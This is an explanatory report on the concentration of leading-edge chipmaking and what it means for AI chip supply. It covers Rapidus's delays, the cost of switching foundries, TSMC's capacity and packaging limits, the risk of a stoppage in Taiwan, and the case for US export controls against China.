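*日本Rapidus因AI拉高客户要求推迟尖端芯片量产* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that Rapidus confirmed the delay the same day and attributed it to potential customers whose demands kept growing as AI advanced. The company said it had intended to write a single design kit that met everyone's needs before starting production, not the two that Nikkei describes, and would now proceed in stages. The staged plan is sensible in itself, since TSMC also begins with easier products and offers different kits for different uses. But a Global Times account of the Nikkei report adds that Rapidus has trouble with stable mass production and is well behind on memory cells. Customers' rising demands may explain the late AI kit, but they do not explain the memory problem, which also threatens the standard chips because those need SRAM too.

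On this schedule, Rapidus would trail TSMC by about two years with its standard chips and by at least two and a half years with the AI chips that customers are most likely to order in volume.

#### The customers

Many companies have shown interest in Rapidus, but in July 2026 James found no customer committed to volume production. In April 2025 Nikkei reported that Rapidus was in talks with Apple, Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft (Reuters, *Japan's Rapidus in talks with Apple, Google to mass-produce chips, Nikkei reports*). A year later it was talking to more than 60 companies and had quoted preliminary prices to about ten, according to Japanese press reports cited by TrendForce (2026). Fujitsu was planning to have Rapidus make a 1.4nm AI chip, but Rapidus does not expect to run that process in volume until about 2029.

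In October Rapidus announced 17 partners, including the design-software company Synopsys and India's Infosys, which will help customers design chips. One investor told Okasaka and Nussey that the deals were "not yet evidence of commercial traction". Rapidus expected to make the first customer-designed test chips by late 2026. Those would be much better evidence, as long as the memory on them works.

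### Moving a design from one foundry to another

A chip design begins as a description of what the circuit should do, written in a specialised programming language. Engineers can take that description to any foundry, but most of the later work is specific to one foundry's manufacturing process. Software translates the description into small standard circuits that the foundry has defined. The designers then place and wire those circuits according to the foundry's rules, check the timing against its measurements and add ready-made blocks for memory and input/output. To change foundries, they have to repeat that work, license or redesign the blocks for the new process, pay for new masks (the plates that carry the chip's patterns) and run new test chips.

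Foundries keep the cost low for customers who stay. TSMC has made the design rules of A13 compatible with those of its predecessor, A14, so that customers can reuse their work. Stan notes that Intel promises the same for designs moving from 18A to 18A-P. Nobody offers such compatibility between competing foundries.

Only very large customers can easily afford a second foundry, because the cost of adapting a chip to it has to be spread over many wafers. Suppose the work costs $200 million and a wafer is priced at $20,000. The work adds $10,000 per wafer if the company buys 20,000 wafers there over the chip's life, but only $1,000 if it buys 200,000. Customers that large need a lot of wafers, and Rapidus plans to start at 6,000 a month and reach 25,000 about a year later, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus targets 2nm mass production in 2027*. At the starting rate, an order for 200,000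 wafers would take its whole output for almost three years.

Some potential customers also fear losing their place in TSMC's queue. An executive at one of them told Okasaka and Nussey that the company could not return to TSMC if a move to Rapidus failed. TSMC has not announced any such policy, but when its capacity is short, a customer that gives up its allocation may wait a long time to get it back.

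### Can subsidy and a second source support a fourth firm?

Demand is the best argument for a fourth firm. Akira Minamikawa, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, expects TSMC to keep most of the market but sees plenty of customers in the remaining 20 percent who can't get capacity because their orders are small or a low priority for TSMC. Some also want a supplier outside Taiwan in case China moves against the island. Koike told Okasaka and Nussey that one or two companies were "nowhere near enough". Rapidus promises small customers short production times, and a start-up designing its first chip wouldn't have to convert an existing design from TSMC's process.

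Rapidus would need a large but conceivable share of the sales that TSMC doesn't capture. In mid-2026, TSMC was selling about $31 billion of chips at 7nm and below each quarter. If that was 80 percent of the market, other foundries had about $31 billion a year to compete for. To sell 25,000 wafers a month at $20,000 each, Rapidus would need $6 billion a year, or about a fifth of that amount.

A state can also subsidise the fixed cost of entry and so bring in a firm that would not enter on market terms. Differences in design rules between manufacturers would then help the newcomer keep the customers it won, because switching would be expensive for them.

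However, chipmakers must pay the fixed cost again with every node. Rapidus plans to begin building a second Hokkaido fab for 1.4nm chips in fiscal 2027, before the first has earned significant revenue. DIGITIMES's *Rapidus reportedly plans second Hokkaido fab for 1.4nm chips* describes a widening funding gap. Japan's economy minister said in October that the government would support the company until it could support itself. Rapidus is aiming for positive operating cash flow in fiscal 2029 and a stock market listing in fiscal 2031, and the delay to its AI chips makes both harder. One government official told Okasaka and Nussey that nobody would know for ten years whether the project had succeeded, and that no one would be able to take responsibility.

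A chipmaker also cannot buy manufacturing experience quickly. When an analyst asked in July about Samsung's profits and Intel's political backing, Wei answered that both were nice to have but that customers choose a foundry for its technology, its manufacturing and their trust in it. TSMC has an interest in that answer, but its competitors' records support it. Samsung has ample money and decades of experience, but it still struggled with yield at 3nm. Intel signed what it calls its first outside customer only after more than a year of 18A production.

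Samsung and Intel are also Rapidus's main competitors for customers who want an alternative to TSMC. Both already produce 2nm-class chips and can fill part of their fabs with their own products, which Rapidus cannot do. For now, the case against a fourth firm is stronger than the case for one. Japan could probably keep Rapidus open for years, but Samsung and Intel are safer choices for a customer prepared to pay for a second design. A long shortage at all three firms would improve Rapidus's chances, and TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, expects very strong demand until 2029 or 2030.

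Terafab, the Musk-backed fab project, could avoid part of this problem because Musk's companies would be natural buyers of its chips. It would still need a process and people who could run it at a good yield. It would have both if TSMC ran the fabs, the condition TSMC set in October. Terafab would then add capacity, but there would still be only three companies able to run a leading-edge process.

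## What the concentration means for AI chip supply and export controls

AI chip production is concentrated almost entirely in one of the three leading-edge firms. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design most of the world's AI accelerators, and TSMC makes nearly all of them, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Huawei, which relies on a separate supply chain, had roughly 6 percent of AI chips in 2025.

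Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures concentration in each layer of the AI supply chain with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage market shares. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same concentration. If TSMC made 94 percent of AI chips in 2025 and one Chinese company made the rest, the index would be 94² + 6² = 8,872, equivalent to about 1.1 equal-sized firms. US antitrust agencies consider a market highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800.

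### TSMC's sales and the nodes that AI chips use

The table combines results from TSMC (2025), TSMC (2026) and 박 (2026), in *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대*.

| | Q3 2025 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $33.1 billion | $40.2 billion | $46.7 billion |
| Share of wafer revenue: 2nm | none | 3% | 8% |
| 3nm | 23% | 30% | 33% |
| 5nm | 37% | 33% | 28% |
| 7nm | 14% | 11% | 10% |
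| Gross margin | 59.5% | 67.7% | 66.4% |
| Operating margin | 50.6% | 60.3% | 58.7% |

High-performance computing, which includes AI chips and other demanding processors, made up 68 percent of TSMC's revenue in the latest quarter (Nordqvist, 2026, *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*). Gross margin slipped that quarter because new 2nm lines are expensive to start up, but it was almost seven percentage points higher than a year earlier.

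Most AI accelerators are made at least one node behind the newest process. Nvidia's H100 and its successor, Blackwell, use versions of TSMC's 5nm process, and heise online's *TSMC achieves record revenue and doesn't believe in a bursting AI bubble* credits accelerators with keeping 5nm revenue high in 2025. Nvidia's Rubin and Amazon's Trainium3 use 3nm, but AMD chose 2nm for the main dies (single pieces of silicon cut from the wafer) of the accelerators it planned for 2026. Designers of very large dies have good reason to wait until a new node's yields improve. A chipmaker therefore doesn't need a 2nm process to make competitive AI chips, which ought to help Samsung and Intel, but so far it has barely reduced TSMC's share.

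### From wafers to accelerators

The H100's die covers 814 square millimetres. A common approximation for the number of whole dies on a wafer of diameter d, where each die has area A, is:

dies = π(d/2)²/A − πd/√(2A)

The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. For a 300mm wafer, this gives 86.8 − 23.4, or about 63 dies. At an assumed yield of 70 percent, 44 of them work. An allocation of 10,000 wafers a month produces about 440,000 good dies a month, or 5.3 million a year. By comparison, Epoch AI estimates that the five largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips in total by late 2025. Blackwell joins two dies of roughly this size, so the same wafers would make about 220,000 Blackwells a month.

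The wafer is a small part of an accelerator's price. CSET estimated that a 5nm wafer cost $17,000 in 2020, or about $390 per good die. Nvidia launched the H100 at $34,000, so doubling the wafer price would add little more than 1 percent. But without wafers, no accelerators can be made. Akimitsu also concludes that, across the whole supply chain, a chokepoint threatens its customers mainly through lost supply and much less through higher prices.

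TSMC's allocation decisions limit how much AI computing power each company can add. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that Nvidia and Apple take most of the advanced capacity, and that Amazon has recently secured more at 3nm. AI agents also need more central processors in data centres, and these compete for the same wafers because nearly all their designers are TSMC customers. TSMC's C.C. Wei has said that the company doesn't "play favorites" when capacity is short (quoted in Wccftech's *TSMC Is Pouring $56 Billion Into New Fabs*).

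TSMC also decides how much of its customers' stated demand to believe. Wei told analysts in July that each customer's forecast might be honest but that the total was not accurate. TSMC checks the progress of data centre sites and server racks so that its chips don't end up in storage. It has also sent a team to the United States to examine power supplies, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*.

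### Memory, packaging or wafers

An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked on top of each other, and advanced packaging, which joins the stacks to the logic dies. TSMC's main packaging method is called CoWoS. Output can't exceed the scarcest of the three:

accelerators = the smallest of (good dies ÷ dies per accelerator), (HBM stacks ÷ stacks per accelerator) and packaging capacity

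A Blackwell B200 has two logic dies and eight HBM stacks. The 440,000 dies in the example would need about 1.8 million stacks a month, and any shortfall would leave some finished dies unused until more stacks arrived.

Epoch AI judged that memory was perhaps the tightest limit on AI chip supply in late 2025. By July 2026, packaging was probably tighter. Wei said on a call that month that a packaging shortage was limiting customers' growth, and he welcomed a rival packaging technology from Intel because it would help TSMC sell more wafers. It could only do so if TSMC had, or could make, wafers that customers couldn't get packaged. But on the same call, he also said the gap between supply and demand for leading-edge wafers was very big.

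Wafers at 3nm and 2nm have since become at least as serious a limit. Chen found both nodes and CoWoS in short supply in September, and in October TSMC told investors that supply would be tighter in 2027 than in 2026. Packaging is also quicker to expand. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* puts the wait for packaging equipment at up to eight months, whereas 张 reports that a 3nm fab TSMC announced in October will not start volume production until the first half of 2028. Memory remains scarce too. In July, Li (2026) listed it in *Weekly news roundup* among the parts of the supply chain where AI demand was growing faster than supply.

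A packaging shortage does little to weaken TSMC's position, because TSMC also does close to 90 percent of the advanced packaging for AI accelerators. It can also shift packaging capacity between customers. *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026) reports that Morgan Stanley expects AMD's share to rise and Nvidia's to fall in 2027. Memory, by contrast, comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, and on Akimitsu's figures that market is as concentrated as one with 2.4 firms of equal size.

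### A stoppage in Taiwan

Most of TSMC's fabs and most of its packaging are in Taiwan. TSMC has coped well with earthquakes. It had over 70 percent of its machines working again within ten hours of a magnitude 7.2 earthquake in April 2024. A blockade by China would be much harder to withstand. Taiwan imports more than 95 percent of its energy and stores less than two weeks' supply of liquefied natural gas, which generates over 40 percent of its electricity. Fabs also need a steady flow of imported chemicals, spare parts and visiting engineers.

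Chips already in data centres would keep working, so the damage would grow gradually. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. If the total stock grows at the same pace, it multiplies by about 2.5 each year, and a year without new chips would leave the world with about 40 percent of the AI computing power it would otherwise have had. Chips in transit and production outside Taiwan would reduce the loss, but restarting fabs after a war could take far longer than a year.

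TSMC's first fab in Arizona has been in volume production since late 2024 and can make Blackwell dies. The second, for 3nm, is built, and TSMC has moved the start of production up to the third quarter of 2027. In July the company added $100 billion to its Arizona plans, for a total of $265 billion, to pay for more packaging plants and for fabs at 2nm and below. Wei gave no firm schedule and said the pace would depend on demand.

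Arizona is only a partial hedge against a stoppage in Taiwan, and it will remain a small one until about 2028. In 2025, when the plan stood at $165 billion, TSMC expected the finished site to hold around 30 percent of its capacity at 2nm and below. The larger plan may raise that share, but TSMC is also building thirteen fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan, compared with five or six abroad. Arizona also can't replace Taiwan's packaging until the American packaging plants open. TSMC develops its new processes in Taiwan, so a long stoppage there would delay future nodes everywhere.

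### The argument for export controls

A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain with so few suppliers that whoever controls them can deny the product to others. The argument for using leading-edge chipmaking as one has four premises:

1. Frontier AI needs large numbers of advanced chips.
2. Very few companies can make those chips.
3. The United States and its allies can direct those companies.
4. A country denied the chips cannot soon build an industry to make its own.

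If all four premises are true, Washington can limit how much AI computing power China has. If they are only partly true, the controls would delay China or raise its costs without stopping it.

### The legal means

US jurisdiction over a Taiwanese factory rests on the foreign direct product rule. The rule can apply US export law to a product made abroad if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if the plant that made it depends on American equipment. Every leading-edge fab uses American machines. The Commerce Department applied the rule to Huawei in 2020, which ended TSMC's direct sales to the company, and extended it in October 2022 to advanced AI chips for China generally.

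Since 2023 the main threshold for those chips has been a figure called total processing performance:

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

The H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of about 15,800, more than three times the limit of 4,800. Nvidia designed the H20 for China with a score of about 2,400, but the United States began requiring a licence to export it there in April 2025. The government loosened its policy later that year, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing licence applications for the more capable H200 case by case.

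The United States also restricts sales of advanced chipmaking equipment to China, and the Netherlands and Japan have adopted similar controls. In December 2024 Washington added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to its restrictions. A January 2025 rule requires foundries to check their customers. Foundries must presume that a chip made at 16nm or below is a restricted AI chip unless an approved designer or packaging company shows otherwise, for example by confirming that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Washington has revised its chip controls almost every year, so exporters need to check these thresholds against the current regulations.

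### Whether frontier AI needs the newest chips

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on only 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. The H800 was an H100 with slower connections to other chips, made by TSMC and legal to export until October 2023. Critics of the controls often cite V3, and it does show that skilled engineers can do a great deal with limited hardware. But it is weaker evidence against the controls than it looks, because the chips came from the supply chain that the controls now restrict.

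A developer can also make up for older chips by using more of them. Epoch AI estimates that computing performance per dollar doubles every 2.5 years and energy efficiency every 2.7 years. A country stuck with five-year-old technology would therefore pay about four times as much for the same computing power and use about 3.6 times as much electricity. A determined state could afford that for a few projects, but would struggle much more to match a rival's entire AI industry, particularly if it also had trouble making enough of the older chips. The first premise is sound as a claim about cost and scale, but no single model strictly requires advanced chips.

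### SMIC and Huawei

SMIC, China's largest foundry, has made 7nm-class chips without EUV. It prints the finest layers in several exposures, as Intel did at 10nm. This takes longer and creates more chances for defects. The research firm TechInsights found such a chip in a Huawei phone in 2023. In December 2025 it identified a newer SMIC process in another Huawei phone, which it described as 5nm-class but considerably less dense than TSMC's and Samsung's 5nm processes.

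These chips show that SMIC can manufacture at the nodes used for many current accelerators, but they are less evidence of how many it can make. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that close to 40 percent of Huawei's latest AI chips worked, up from about 20 percent a year earlier. For a die the size of the H100's, a 40 percent yield gives 25 good dies per wafer, compared with 44 at the 70 percent yield assumed for TSMC. SMIC would need about 1.75 times as many wafers to produce the same number of good dies, and each die would be slower.

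Huawei has published a plan to release new Ascend accelerators every year through 2028, with memory of its own design. The first of them, the Ascend 950, was to perform about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, less than a quarter of the B200's rate. Huawei makes up for some of the difference by linking very large numbers of chips, which uses more electricity.

The figures for Huawei's output conflict. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's share, 6 percent, implies a higher number if the world bought more than 3.3 million AI chips in 2025, which it almost certainly did. Kessler may have underestimated how many chips SMIC could make, and Huawei also had a stock of dies that SMIC did not make.

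### How chips get past the controls

In 2024 TechInsights took apart a Huawei accelerator and found a die made by TSMC, which had stopped supplying Huawei four years earlier. TSMC halted shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the die. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, later reported that Huawei had obtained more than two million TSMC dies this way.

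At 44 good dies per wafer, two million dies take about 45,000 wafers, less than a month's output from one large fab. A foundry can therefore make a serious mistake without noticing anything odd in its total sales, which is why the 2025 rule puts the burden of proof on the customer. The case weakens the third premise less than it first appears to, because TSMC stopped supplying the dies when the evidence emerged, and no comparable supply has come to light since. But it shows that a government can have authority over a company without knowing where its chips go.

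Finished accelerators are harder to track than dies. Epoch AI estimates that through the end of 2025, smugglers brought chips into China with the combined computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s. The estimate is very uncertain, but even the low figure would be a serious failure of enforcement. If the median of 660,000 is right, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI computing power, and the total was equivalent to about two million H100s, a small amount for a country of its size and wealth. Despite heavy smuggling, the controls appear to have held China well below what its companies would have bought.

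### Chipmakers or equipment makers

TSMC, Samsung and Intel all depend on ASML for EUV machines, and Akimitsu gives leading-edge lithography the maximum score of 10,000. By that measure, ASML is a tighter chokepoint than TSMC. American companies such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA also sell machines that are very hard to replace.

Whether TSMC or ASML is the more important chokepoint depends on the aim. A foundry can stop an order within days, so control over TSMC works quickly, but it only denies chips to a buyer. Control over ASML prevents the buyer from becoming a producer, though slowly, because machines already delivered keep running for years. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China, which is the main reason SMIC has to resort to multiple exposures. The fourth premise therefore depends more on equipment makers than on the three chipmakers.

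The equipment controls have had a large gap, however. ASML, which got more than a third of its 2024 revenue from China, kept selling older lithography machines there, and SMIC uses machines of that kind to make its 7nm-class chips. China is also developing its own EUV machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a prototype in Shenzhen could generate EUV light but had not yet made a working chip, and that people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for doing so. Much better equipped companies have failed to get from a first success to reliable volume production, so reaching that stage in the early 2030s would be fast.

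### Whether controls build up the rival

The most serious objection to the controls is that they create the industry they are meant to prevent. Chinese companies that would have bought from Nvidia now have to consider Huawei, and their orders give SMIC money and practice. Khan and Flynn (2020) favoured restricting equipment so that China would remain dependent on imported chips. Banning the chips as well removes the imports that strategy relies on.

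China was already trying to replace foreign chips before the controls. It set up a national semiconductor fund in 2014, and much of what followed would probably have happened without the controls. The effect of extra orders also depends on what limits Huawei's output. If Huawei can already sell every accelerator that SMIC and its memory suppliers can make, a ban on Nvidia's chips makes buyers wait longer but does little to raise output in the short run. That seems to have been the case in 2025, when HBM supply and chip yields limited Huawei more than demand did.

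Over ten years the balance could change, because guaranteed demand makes it easier to finance fabs and domestic equipment. The equipment controls counter this by making each new fab less productive. Selling China more Nvidia chips while keeping the equipment controls would take some business from Huawei, but it would also give Chinese AI developers more computing power immediately. The choice depends on whether the next few years of AI development matter more than the decade after them, which can't be determined from the economics of chipmaking.
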